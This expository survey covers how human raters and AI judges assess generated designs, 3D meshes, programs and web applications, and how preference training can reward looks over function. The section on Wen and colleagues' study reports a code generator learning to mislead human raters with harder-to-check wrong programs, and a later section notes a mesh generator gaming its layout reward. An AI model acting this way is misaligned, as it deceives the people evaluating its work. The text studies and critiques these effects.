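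Comparing trained and untrained raters on the same pictures is a useful test for developers. If the trained raters do better, the pictures contain relevant information, and better raters may be worth paying for. If both groups do equally badly, the pictures may lack information the raters need. For stiffness, a calculation is better still, and developers can run one on every design before anyone votes, as in the later case of the car wheels.

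### What people can judge by eye

People are much more used to seeing things fall over than to seeing brackets bend. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. Their answers were right 66% of the time. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* gives a similar average of about 70% for ten-block stacks. The towers in such experiments are harder to judge than everyday stacks, which tend to be more obviously stable or unstable.

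The errors were systematic. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with an exact physics simulation, but at 0.92 with one that added slight uncertainty about each block's position and a force about as strong as a light tap. Battaglia and colleagues take this as evidence that people run rough physical simulations in their heads. People rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, even though it stood in the exact simulation. It fell in almost all the simulations with added uncertainty.

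They were wrong about that tower according to the exact simulation, but their judgment was reasonable by a designer's standards, since a mug that falls over when someone touches the table is not much use. People seem to judge how much disturbance an object can take, which is often what a stability requirement is meant to capture. They are worse at judging whether an object meets a precise threshold.

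People can also take weight into account if they can see which parts are heavy. In another experiment, Battaglia and colleagues used colors to show which blocks were ten times as heavy as the others. People's predictions changed when the heavy and light blocks swapped places, much as the simulation's did. Showing a generated object's heavy parts in a different color might therefore help raters judge whether it will stand.

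Single objects allow a more precise test. A symmetrical object with base radius R and its center of mass at height h tips over at an angle of

critical angle = arctan(R/h).

In *Perception of physical stability and center of mass of 3-D objects* (2015), Cholewiak, Fleming and Singh had people tilt virtual tapered cylinders until each one seemed equally likely to fall or to right itself. The cylinders looked like solid wood and ranged from as tall as they were wide to two and a half times as tall. On average, the 13 people in the analysis came close to the physically correct angle, though they somewhat underestimated the stability of the squat shapes and overestimated that of the tall ones. Doubling an object's volume did not change their answers, which is correct because only the shape matters.

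A mug with a dragon on one side is asymmetrical, so its critical angle depends on the direction in which it tilts. *Visual perception of the physical stability of asymmetric three-dimensional objects* (2013), an earlier study by the same researchers, used skewed cones to test whether people can see this. People judged fairly well how the critical angle changed with direction. They judged an object's overall stability mainly by the direction in which it would fall most easily.

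Small differences in stability are harder to judge. In *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), adults and young children judged which way a tilted object would fall. For two objects whose critical angles differed by 8.5 degrees, the adults' estimates differed by only 3.8 degrees, and the children's did not reliably differ. Both groups expected objects to fall at smaller tilts than they would. Cholewiak and colleagues found no such general bias, but their participants overestimated the stability of tall shapes, which is the more dangerous error for anyone designing a vase.

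The ability also depends on what is inside the object. Cholewiak and colleagues note that people presumably assume a uniform density unless something suggests otherwise. Suppose the dragon mug has a base 4 centimeters in radius, and its center of mass is 5 centimeters up and 1 centimeter toward the handle. It falls toward the handle when tilted past arctan(3/5), about 31 degrees. If the printer leaves the base hollow and makes the dragon solid, the center of mass might move to 7 centimeters up and 3 centimeters toward the handle. The mug would then fall when tilted past arctan(1/7), about 8 degrees, although it looks the same.

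Skill at judging how objects fall may not carry over to judging strength, either. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that people can see at a glance whether a branch will support a child, but their experiments used only rigid blocks, which never bend. Stiffness is also easy to misjudge. Making a beam twice as deep and half as wide uses the same amount of material but makes it four times as stiff against a downward load. A thin diagonal brace can stiffen a frame more than thickening all its bars. Ulu and colleagues point out that people estimate areas and volumes in daily life but need particular experience to judge the strength of an arbitrary shape.

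### Experts and AI models as judges

Several recent benchmarks use vision-language models, AI systems that take in both pictures and text, in place of human raters. *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) had people and such models judge whether generated CAD parts matched reference parts, and compared their judgments with measurements of the geometry. The people and the models agreed strongly with one another but only moderately with the measurements. The human consensus had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.55 against the geometry, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed among themselves on 27 pairs where the AI judge contradicted a geometric measure, and they sided with the AI on 23 of them. The judge was a good substitute for a person looking at the part, but it also missed what a person would miss.

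Some AI judges are designed to reproduce human preferences. *BrickBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-designed toy-brick models, checked its judge against 4,080 choices by 102 people, who saw four views of each model. Agreement with those choices makes the judge a cheaper source of preference feedback, but it doesn't show whether the judge can tell which model would fall apart when someone picks it up.

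Asking an AI judge about function may not change its answer much. *VisionQ* (2026) tested AI judges on pictures produced by computer-vision methods, and the strongest agreed with experts 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. Naming the criterion made little difference, and asking about overall preference kept most of the agreement. In *Text-to-CadQuery*, a stricter, more engineering-focused wording changed the judge's answer for only 5% of pairs. Neither test was about strength, but a developer who asks a model to score strength should check that the scores aren't mostly based on looks.

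That check should be against measurements wherever possible. In *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark for optical-fiber designs, two photonics experts rated 120 proposals on qualities including physical validity and whether a factory could make them. *PCFBench* reports substantial agreement between the two and treats it as a measure of reliability. Specialists are more likely than an online crowd to agree for the right reasons, but the bracket experiment shows why agreement alone doesn't prove that ratings are correct. *PCFBench* also scores designs automatically, which provides separate evidence. *Enginuity* (2026), which covers engineering diagrams, compared its AI judges with one expert on 15 answers and found a kappa of 0.40. That sample is too small to show much about how far engineers could trust the judges.

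*How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (2026) tested structures that AI models had designed and found many that looked nearly identical to a correct design but failed tests of span and deflection. A judge who went by appearance alone would have passed most of these.

Models can also reason about forces instead of comparing pictures, though the evidence on how well they do it dates quickly. In *SoM-1K* (2025), the best of eight models solved 56.6% of textbook problems in the strength of materials. Models sometimes did better with an expert's written description of a diagram than with the diagram itself, which suggests that some errors came from misreading the picture rather than from bad mechanics. Those models are now more than a year old, but *CivilBench* (November 2026) still finds that strong visual recognition doesn't guarantee reliable reasoning about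 civil and structural engineering.

A model that can run software can set up the deformation calculation for a bracket instead of estimating the answer from its picture. An engineer could then check whether the model had entered the right loads, supports and material.

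## Votes on generated 3D models, and whether the mesh is closed

The bracket raters could see the whole shape but had no way to calculate how far it would bend. Checking whether a mesh is closed takes no engineering knowledge, because a program only has to count the faces that meet at each edge. But people can easily miss a gap by eye, because it may be on the far side of the object or too small to see.

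On the website 3D Arena, people vote on meshes that different AI systems generated from the same picture. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) analyzes 123,243 votes that 8,096 users cast on 19 systems between June 2024 and May 2025. Half of the users voted eight times or fewer.

Voters see two anonymous models side by side and can rotate them, zoom in, and switch to a wireframe view, which shows the lines between the polygons. The site also lists each model's polygon count. This is a much better display than the single camera in the robot hand experiment. A voter can turn a mug over and see a large hole in its base, or look at it from above and see a sealed lid.

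The site gives voters little guidance because Ebert wanted to learn which criteria people would apply on their own. The votes therefore show which model people liked better on a screen. Nobody asked voters to imagine printing or using the object, and Ebert doesn't report how often they opened the wireframe view. Ebert also flagged 31 accounts whose votes differed sharply from the majority's. This is a reasonable way to find fraud, but like the expert-finding model for the brackets, it treats agreement as a sign of quality.

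### What the voters preferred

3D Arena ranks the systems by Elo rating, a scale from chess. Every system starts at 1,200 points and gains points by winning. Elo's formula for the chance of winning is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one Bradley–Terry point equal to about 174 Elo points.

| Comparison | Elo lead | Implied share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splats over meshes | 16.6 | 52% |
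| TRELLIS as splats over TRELLIS as a mesh | 78 | 61% |
| Textured over untextured models | 144.1 | 70% |
| InstantMesh over InstantMesh with rebuilt polygons | 262 | 82% |

Gaussian splats are clouds of soft, colored blobs that blend into a picture of the object from any angle. They have no surface that could be open or closed, so printing one requires converting it to a mesh first. Ebert notes that they are also hard to animate and edit, but voters still slightly preferred them.

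The 16.6-point lead is an average over only three splat systems, weighted by their votes. Two of them rank first and second. The third, LGM, ranks 16th but has more votes than the other two combined, so it pulls the average down. If each system counted equally, the lead would be about 84 points. Either way, the figure depends heavily on which systems happen to produce splats.

TRELLIS allows a cleaner comparison because it can output the same object as splats or as a mesh. The splats lead by 78 points. Ebert attributes this to how the site displays them. The site adds lighting and shading to the meshes but shows the splats without lighting, which makes the splats look bright and vivid. Some votes may reflect these display settings more than the objects. Showing both versions under the same lighting would test this.

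Ebert's largest gap is for texture, the colors and patterns on a model's surface. Ebert compares different systems, not the same objects with and without texture, so the textured systems may also produce better shapes. Hi3DGen, which produces untextured meshes, ranks 11th, above several systems that add texture. But if voters do reward texture, training a generator on their votes would optimize for something that is lost when the object is printed in one color of plastic.

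Voters also gave a low rank to the one system designed for good topology. In 3D graphics, topology usually means the layout of the polygons. Artists like four-sided polygons, or quads, arranged in long continuous rows, because these meshes are easy to edit and bend predictably in animation. Mathematicians also use the word for properties such as whether a surface is closed, which doesn't depend on how good the polygon layout is.

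The system, IM-MA, takes shapes from a generator called InstantMesh and rebuilds their polygons with MeshAnything, which imitates artists' meshes. It won only 19.2% of its comparisons and came 18th of 19, while InstantMesh alone came eighth. However, voters may have disliked coarse or damaged shapes without having any opinion about polygon layout. IM-MA's meshes mostly had fewer than 1,000 polygons, compared with a median of about 64,000 for all the meshes, so they would have looked coarser. Rebuilding can also damage the shape. In *Mesh-Pro*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found visible breaks in 94% of the meshes that MeshAnything's second version made from detailed shapes.

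Among the other systems, meshes with more polygons tended to do better, but the correlation of 0.147 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Each system also tends to produce its own range of polygon counts, so we can't tell from the votes whether people like dense meshes or the systems that make them.

Ebert contrasts these results with professional practice, where animation requires a clean layout, and suggests a psychological explanation, which is that people notice color and brightness within a fraction of a second but have to inspect structure deliberately. This is plausible, but there is only anecdotal evidence that the site's users say they value clean layouts. The voters may not be the professionals, and may want different things. For a background object in a video game, appearance may matter most.

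Ebert proposes a separate vote in which people see only the wireframe and the polygon count. That should measure layout better, but it would help less with checking whether the mesh is closed. Hardly anyone could find one missing triangle among 64,000, though a program can do it almost instantly.

### Five questions instead of one

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *3DGen-Bench*, divided the judgment into parts. They had 19 systems generate 11,220 models from 1,020 texts and pictures, then asked members of the public and expert annotators five questions about them:

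- whether the shape is plausible
- how fine its details are
- how good the texture is
- whether the texture fits the shape
- whether the model matches the request

For each question, a voter can choose either model, declare a tie, or answer that both are bad. The last option records that both models failed, which an ordinary comparison can't do. The experts also gave each model an absolute score.

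Asking separate questions makes it harder for an attractive texture to compensate for a bad shape. A developer could train on the answers about shape alone, or set a minimum score for them. But none of the questions is about function. The closest is about plausibility, which counts against distorted shapes and floating fragments. A mug with a sealed lid or a mesh with a missing triangle has neither of these faults.

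Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the votes on each question, and suggest using it to improve generators. Voters on 3D Arena could rotate an object, but the reward model receives only pictures of each object from four sides, so a hole that none of the pictures shows can't affect the score.

### Checking a cube

A cube made of triangles has 8 vertices and 12 triangles, two for each face. The triangles have 36 sides in total. In a closed surface, exactly two triangles share each edge, so the mesh has 18 edges, made up of the cube's own 12 and a diagonal across each of its six faces. To check a mesh, a program lists the three edges of every triangle and counts how often each edge appears. If every count is exactly two, the surface has no gaps.

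Removing one of the two triangles on the cube's underside leaves three edges that each border only one triangle, so the cube fails the check. It looks the same from above, so raters who saw only that view would have to guess whether the mesh was closed, as with the leaking mugs.

The cube also no longer has a definite volume. Software can calculate a mesh's volume by joining each triangle to one chosen point to make a pyramid, then adding up the pyramids' volumes, subtracting those whose triangles face the point. For a closed surface, the total is the same wherever the point is, so a cube 10 centimeters on a side always comes to 1,000 cubic centimeters. With the triangle missing, the total is 1,000 if the point is a bottom corner, about 917 if it is the center of the cube, and about 833 if it is on the top face. None of these answers is more correct, so any weight or center of mass based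 on them is also arbitrary.

Counting edges doesn't catch every fault. If one triangle of the closed cube faces inward, every edge still borders two triangles, but the computed volume is wrong. A thorough check also confirms that neighboring triangles face the same side of the surface and that the surface doesn't pass through itself.

A cube that looks perfect from every angle can also fail the count. Many files store the six faces separately, each with its own four corners, so that shading can change sharply from one face to the next. The cube then has 24 vertices and 30 edges, and 24 of those edges border only one triangle. Programs usually fix this by merging vertices that share a position before they count.

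Before printing, a program called a slicer cuts the model into thin horizontal layers. Each cut through the surface produces an outline, which the printer fills with plastic. The cube with a gap underneath may print normally, because every cut passes through four intact walls and gives a complete square. If the same cube is laid on its side, the gap is in a wall, and many outlines no longer close. Depending on the program and its settings, the slicer might join the loose ends with a straight line, patch the hole before slicing, or drop the broken outlines and leave part of the object missing. A straight line restores the flat wall of a cube but would flatten part of a mug's curved wall.

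Repairing a mesh can also make it watertight but leave the object unusable. If someone models a mug as a single sheet with no thickness, its rim is a ring of open edges, and a program that closes every hole will seal the top of the mug. The same problem occurs with household objects regenerated for 3D printing.

### Training on taste and distance

Several recent generators take a cloud of points on the surface of a target shape and build a mesh one polygon at a time, much as a language model writes text. They first learn to imitate existing meshes, but their outputs often have holes or missing parts. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training, in which they compare the generator's own outputs and train it toward the better ones, often with DPO. The systems differ mainly in how outputs are judged.

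*DeepMesh* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a geometric measure with human preference. The generator makes two meshes of each target. Software measures each mesh's Chamfer distance from the target, roughly the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other. If both meshes are too far from the target, the researchers discard the pair. If only one is close enough, it wins. If both are close enough, volunteers choose the one they find more attractive.

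This resembles how engineers treat requirements and wishes, since an attractive mesh can't win if it strays too far from the target. But Chamfer distance is a poor test of whether a mesh is closed. In their evaluation, Zhao and colleagues compared 1,024 points on each surface. If a mesh has 8,000 triangles, roughly the average in their training data, a triangle of typical size has about a one in eight chance of containing any of those points, so removing it would usually leave the score almost unchanged. The volunteers could reject meshes with visible holes, but they would also miss small gaps.

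Training on 5,000 such pairs reduced the average Chamfer distance by 12%. In a user study that included two older systems, the trained version won 37% of the votes and the untrained version 34%. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how many of the meshes were closed.

### Training on open edges

*Mesh-RFT* (2025) replaces the volunteers with three automatic measures. One is the boundary edge ratio, the share of edges that border only one face. It is zero for a closed mesh and 3/18, or 17%, for the cube with a missing triangle. Another is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. It is more sensitive to a single missing part than the average distance is.

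The third measure, the topology score, concerns layout. Software merges pairs of triangles into quads where it can, then scores the result. The share of quads counts for 40%, the regularity of their side lengths for 30%, how close their corners are to right angles for 20%, and their similarity to neighboring quads for 10%. None of these depends directly on whether the mesh is closed.

The generator makes eight meshes of each target, which gives 28 possible pairs. A pair enters the training data only if one mesh is better on all three measures, so a tidy layout can't compensate for extra open edges, as it could if the developers added the scores together. One drawback is that the preferred mesh may not be closed, since a mesh with 12 open edges can be preferred to one with 20. Another is that a pair of closed meshes never enters the training data, because neither has fewer open edges.

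Ordinary DPO treats a whole mesh as good or bad, even though a winning mesh often has messy regions and a losing mesh often has good regions. *Mesh-RFT* therefore uses masked DPO, which first labels each triangle as good if it can merge with a neighbor into a well-shaped quad, and bad otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the good triangles in the winning mesh, lowers the probability of the bad triangles in the losing mesh, and ignores the rest.

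The researchers tested each part of the method on detailed shapes from another generator.

| Training | Hausdorff distance | Topology score | Open edges | User study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after imitation | 0.320 | 76.5 | 0.33% | 30% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by Hausdorff distance | 0.292 | 75.7 | 0.28% | 32% |
| DPO, pairs chosen by all three measures | 0.263 | 77.9 | 0.23% | 35% |
| Masked DPO, all three measures | 0.241 | 79.4 | 0.15% | 40% |

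When the researchers chose pairs by distance alone, the share of open edges fell, but the layout became slightly worse. When they used all three measures, both improved. Masking reduced the share of open edges further, which is a little surprising, because the labels concern the shape of quads and a missing triangle can't receive a label. A possible explanation is that holes tend to appear in messy regions.

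A closed mesh needs a ratio of exactly zero, and the final figure is 0.15%. A mesh of 5,000 triangles has about 7,500 edges, so 0.15% is about 11 open edges, enough for three or four separate missing triangles. *Mesh-RFT* treats a ratio above 0.2% as a sign of trouble, but one missing triangle in a mesh of that size gives a ratio of only 0.04%. The averages don't show how many meshes were completely closed, and the paper includes examples of complicated shapes that still have holes.

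The measures add little computing time. Computing all the scores and masks took less than an hour on one machine, while generating the 80,000 meshes for the training data took about two days on 64 graphics processors.

*QuadGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to unfinished meshes. Its generator produces quads directly, from the bottom of the object to the top. An open edge at the current level is normal, since the next polygon may join there, but an open edge well below that level is probably a permanent gap. The researchers count the faces with such gaps, which they call fractures. To win a comparison, a mesh must have fewer fractures and longer rows of quads.

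Experts ranked five versions of the generator from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The version without post-training averaged 1.3. A version trained on partial meshes with only a basic fracture penalty averaged 3.3, and adding the reward for long rows raised the average to 3.7. Most of the gain therefore came before the developers rewarded layout. The fracture penalty may not explain all of that gain, because training on partial meshes also let the generator learn from larger and more complex examples.

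Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't capture everything artists care about, and suggest adding a reward model trained on professional artists' preferences. This would give them a measure of taste in addition to the fracture count, which detects gaps in the mesh.

### Looking for holes with rays

*Mesh-Pro* gives a mesh zero reward if it has a detectable break or strays too far from the target. Otherwise, the reward depends on how many rings and rows the mesh's quads form.

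To find breaks, software sends imaginary rays toward the mesh from many directions. A ray from outside a closed surface always strikes the outer side first, but a ray that passes through a hole strikes the inner side of the opposite wall. In the open cube, a ray from below would enter through the missing triangle and hit the inside of the top. The software then looks near these hits for faces with an open edge.

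Zhou and colleagues prefer this to counting open edges because many good models consist of several parts. A cartoon figure's arm might be an open tube whose end is hidden inside its sleeve. Counting open edges would penalize the figure, although nobody could see a gap. Their preference makes sense for games, but for printing, a person may still have to join the parts into one solid, and an open tube, like the open cube, has no defined volume.

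The ray test checks the model from every side, so it finds holes that a voter might miss by not turning the model around. It doesn't detect gaps that are invisible from outside, and it can miss very small ones. The software treats the mesh as intact if no more than 0.05% of the first set of rays hit an inner side. One average-sized triangle missing from a mesh of 8,000 would affect only about 0.01% of the rays.

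Zhou and colleagues used a similar test to compare seven generators on detailed shapes. They counted a mesh as broken if more than 1% of the hits were on an inner side. Experts also ranked the meshes from 0 (worst) to 6 (best), considering both breaks and layout.

| Generator | Broken meshes | Share of quads | Experts' average ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastMesh | 99% | 4% | 1.1 |
| MeshAnything V2 | 94% | 54% | 1.5 |
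| DeepMesh | 91% | 64% | 2.8 |
| BPT | 72% | 43% | 2.5 |
| QuadGPT | 50% | 78% | 4.5 |
| Mesh-RFT | 40% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Mesh-Pro | 22% | 81% | 5.2 |

The experts broadly agreed with the ray test, which suggests that people who know what to look for do notice serious damage. But they ranked QuadGPT well above Mesh-RFT, and DeepMesh slightly above BPT, even though the preferred generator in each pair produced more broken meshes. It also had a larger share of quads. The experts may have judged some breaks too small to matter, since each mesh simply passes or fails the test. Still, a developer who trained on their rankings would sometimes be rewarding tidy surfaces over closed ones.

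In Mesh-Pro, post-training changed the layout of the meshes much more than it reduced breaks. It raised the share of quads from 55% to 81% but lowered the share of broken meshes only from 24% to 22%. Most of the improvement over earlier systems came from a better way of encoding polygons as a sequence. With an older encoding, 38% of the meshes were broken before post-training.

When Zhou and colleagues applied the same post-training to the generator with the older encoding, the share of broken meshes rose from 38% to 46%, the share of quads from 72% to 80%, and the experts' ranking from 1.2 to 1.8. The experts thus preferred the version that produced broken meshes more often, even though detectably broken meshes had received zero reward in training. The zero-reward rule still helped, because removing it from the reward for Mesh-Pro substantially increased the number of broken meshes.

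Giving broken meshes zero reward during training is a weaker safeguard than rejecting them after generation, because the generator can still produce them, though less often. The software also compares four meshes at a time, so if all four are broken, they all score zero and the generator learns nothing from that group.

The seriousness of the remaining breaks depends on how the mesh is used. A small crack may never matter in a game character but could make a mug leak. Zhou and colleagues describe most of the breaks in Mesh-Pro's meshes as minor and easy to repair automatically, and report that game developers already use the system. If a mesh counts as broken only when more than 10% of the hits are on an inner side, Mesh-Pro's share of broken meshes falls from 22% to 1%, while DeepMesh's is still 69%.

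Late in training, the generator sometimes produced unnatural rows of quads around joints, which raised the layout reward without improving the mesh. Zhou and colleagues plan to address this with human feedback, which the QuadGPT paper also suggests.

### Rewarding tidiness alone

In *PostMesh*, Kwon (2026) trained MeshFlow, a generator that produces a whole mesh at once instead of polygon by polygon. The reward is a weighted sum that favors a close match to the target's outline and depth from eight directions, long rows of quads, and a sensible number of faces. It penalizes needle-shaped triangles, vertices where too many or too few edges meet, and stray fragments. Open edges affect the reward directly only when they belong to a fragment that covers less than 1% of the surface, so a large hole in the main body lowers the reward only if it changes the outline, depth, or polygon layout.

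For each target, the generator makes 16 meshes, and a gate rejects those with unusually many faults, such as faces that point the wrong way. The limits depend on the other meshes in the group, so some examples remain for difficult shapes, but the best mesh in a bad group can win even if it has holes.

Closedness appears to have improved anyway. In Kwon's measurements, the share of the surface made up of defective faces, including those next to an open edge, fell from 20.6% to 12.1%. Edges shared by more than two faces, which many programs can't handle, fell from 11.0% to 4.8% of all edges, although the reward doesn't measure them. Tidiness and soundness can therefore improve together, but a mesh with defects on 12% of its surface is still far from ready to print.

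Kwon had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare pictures of the results because a study with professional artists would have cost too much. Its instructions were to consider holes and flipped faces as well as layout. It preferred PostMesh to the original MeshFlow in 80% of the comparisons, and to another generator, Mesh Silksong, in 62.5%. On a separate set of objects, however, Mesh Silksong had fewer defects, covering 9.0% of the surface. The model also considered layout and fidelity to the target, and with only 60 objects, 62.5% is close to what chance could produce.

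The five systems differ in how far they reward closedness:

| System | Reward for closedness | Reward for tidy layout |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMesh | None directly; volunteers can reject visible holes | Through the volunteers' taste |
| Mesh-RFT | Yes, for fewer open edges | Yes |
| QuadGPT | Yes, for fewer gaps in the part built so far | Yes |
| Mesh-Pro | Partly, through a gate on breaks visible from outside | Yes |
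| PostMesh | Only for small stray fragments | Yes |

### Testing every mesh

None of these rewards guarantees a closed mesh. A developer who needs one can count the edges of each mesh, discard any that fail, and generate another. If 22% of meshes fail and each attempt is independent, this takes an average of 1.3 attempts. A strict edge count would reject more meshes than the ray test does, and some difficult shapes may fail every time. If only one mesh in ten passed, ten attempts would take about 50 minutes with Mesh-Pro (about five minutes for a typical mesh) and 25 seconds with PostMesh.

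The results of the edge count can also be used as training data. A developer could pair each closed mesh with an open one of the same target, mark the closed one as preferred, and ask people to choose only between closed meshes. The same approach works for requirements that take more than counting to check, such as whether an object stands up, which a physics simulator can test.

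## Programs and web pages judged by people and by tests

Counting edges is enough to tell whether a mesh is closed, but no check that quick can establish that a program is correct, because a program has to give the right answer for every input it might receive and a tester can try only some of them. However, raters can use a program before they judge it, whereas raters on 3D Arena could not use the objects they judged, for example by pouring coffee into a mug.

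Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge programs they can run. Their raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python. The raters had ten minutes for each program and could run it on any input. They earned $9 for a correct verdict they were sure of and $1 for a wrong one. The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. The problems have 34 unit tests on average, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

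In a pilot study, the raters wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. Such tests can miss mistakes, as one of the exercises shows. People are queuing for a film, a ticket costs 25 rubles, and each person pays with a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble bill. The program must work out whether the clerk, who starts with no money, can give everyone change. A program might give three 25s as change for a 100 whenever it can, instead of a 50 and a 25, and so sometimes run out of 25s too early. It would still give the right answer for every queue of six people or fewer, so a rater who tried a few queues of three or four would approve it. But it would give the wrong answer for a queue of seven paying 25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 100 and 50.

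### Training on the two easiest tests

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the generator for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, meaning the two its earlier programs had passed most often. The results of this two-test check correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the raters themselves. The full set of tests correlated with the raters' judgments at only 0.49, so the raters' approval matched the two-test check more closely than it matched actual correctness.

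The generator, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, has about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. After training, raters approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training, raters approved 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after.

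The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the generator's earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and its later program only 26.8%. Yet the earlier program failed the first test the rater wrote, while the later one passed all of the rater's tests.

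Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the generator, rewarding it only when a program passed all the tests for its problem. Raters judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems in the main study. This time the share of correct programs rose, and the raters' tendency to approve wrong programs grew much less than under the two-test reward. The raters' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better. The researchers conclude that the generator had learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses because of gaps in the two-test reward.

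This comparison is good evidence for training on thorough tests but weaker evidence about preference feedback, because no human choices went into the training on programs. A developer who rewarded two easy tests per program to cut costs might get the same result. The study's other half is closer to ordinary RLHF because its reward models learned from people's judgments. In that half, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about long texts. Approval rose by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with the other, again with little gain in correctness.

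### A dispute over the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what it found. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a generator to exploit. The study had three settings, one for programs and two for questions, each of those two with a different reward model. They corrected the problems in one setting and found no evidence there for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique reports that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter disagrees with that defense.

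Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has also happened in practice. But they object to this study as evidence for it, and the failed replication in the only setting they reran is a serious problem. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

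The figures from before the generator was rewarded for winning approval are safer to rely on, because they don't depend on the disputed code. At that point the generator had only learned to imitate correct solutions, but raters who could run its programs and had money at stake still misjudged nearly a third of them.

### Web pages that people can click through

People can judge a web application by using it more easily than they can an algorithmic exercise, because most of what the application does happens on the screen. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site built on this idea. A user asks for a program, two anonymous models each write one, and the site runs both. Users can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again before they vote. The site waits until both programs are ready before showing either, so that users don't favor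 the faster model.

After removing short conversations and those in which nobody ran the code, Zhuo and colleagues had 4,731 votes. Most AI judges predicted these votes better when given the results of running the programs, such as screenshots, as well as the code. For human raters, the researchers rely on earlier studies, which found that people often misjudge a program's correctness if they don't run it. No one has measured how much the site improves people's votes.

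*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to summarize what these voters seemed to care about. According to the summary, voters put correctness and visible design above maintainability, especially for games and web pages. For scientific programs, they put correctness and efficiency first. The model inferred the voters' reasons from their choices, which is weaker evidence than asking them. Still, the summary seems to have captured some of their preferences, because adding it to an AI judge's instructions raised the judge's accuracy on unseen votes from 60.4% to 64.4%.

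### Testing a page while it runs

Someone who judges a web application only by its code or a screenshot can give it credit for features that users can't reach. One broken button on the opening page may block everything behind it. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having an AI agent use each application as a software tester would.

Before the agent starts, a tool adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript to record whether it has run. The agent then clicks, types and looks for unusual cases, without seeing the code or the user's list of requirements. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another AI model reads the parts that haven't run and suggests what to try next. The agent stops when it considers the testing complete, or after 100 steps. Software then merges duplicate pages and maps which actions lead from one page to another.

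Scoring begins after the exploration ends. AI judges rate the application's looks from up to five screenshots and its usability from the record of the session. They also check it against a list of criteria, 13.8 per request on average, and must cite something that happened while the application was running, so code that never ran doesn't count. Looks, usability and agreement with the request each make up a third of the total.

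The researchers compared these scores with people's preferences on 197 pairs of applications from an internal voting site. Six annotators first reviewed the votes and corrected any that seemed careless. The total score agreed with the resulting preference in 168 pairs, or 85.3%.

| Difference between the two total scores | Pairs | Agreement with the human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 74% |
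| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 87% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 87% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98% |

When the scores, measured in standard deviations, were far apart, people and the benchmark disagreed on only one of 50 pairs. In that pair, the rater rejected a plain-looking Sudoku that worked in favor of a polished page whose game crashed soon after it started.

The researchers point out that the vote doesn't show how the rater weighed looks against function. The rater may have admired the page without starting the game, or may have seen the crash and liked the page anyway. Annotators reviewed the vote and kept it, so they either missed the crash too or considered the choice a matter of taste. In each case, DPO training would raise the probability of the game that crashed and lower that of the working Sudoku.

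Voters and the benchmark disagreed on only one pair in 50, but that doesn't prove that voters paid attention to function. A third of the total score is for looks, and the comparison covers only the total. If the better-looking application usually works better too, a voter who never clicked on anything would still agree with the benchmark much of the time.

Appearance predicts usability better when comparing models than when comparing individual applications. In *WebCraftBench*, 17 AI models each built 369 applications. Models whose applications looked better on average also tended to make more usable ones, with a correlation of 0.85. Across individual applications, the correlation was only 0.36, so looks accounted for about 13% of the variation in usability. Appearance is therefore a reasonably good guide for someone choosing which model to subscribe to, but a much poorer one for preference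 training, which uses choices between individual outputs.

Even among the models, looks and usability did not always match. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for looks but sixth for usability, and MiniMax-M3's applications were the least usable, although their looks were only slightly below average.

### What users say they want

People do say that function matters more to them than looks. For *WebCoderBench*, which has the same first author as *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked people at a company that works with the researchers to rank nine aspects of a web application by importance. The researchers turned the rankings into weights, giving more points for higher places.

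| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has the functions the user asked for | 13.8% |
| Has the content the user asked for | 12.5% |
| Quality of the content | 12.1% |
| Quality of the code | 12.0% |
| Performance | 11.5% |
| Accessibility | 9.9% |
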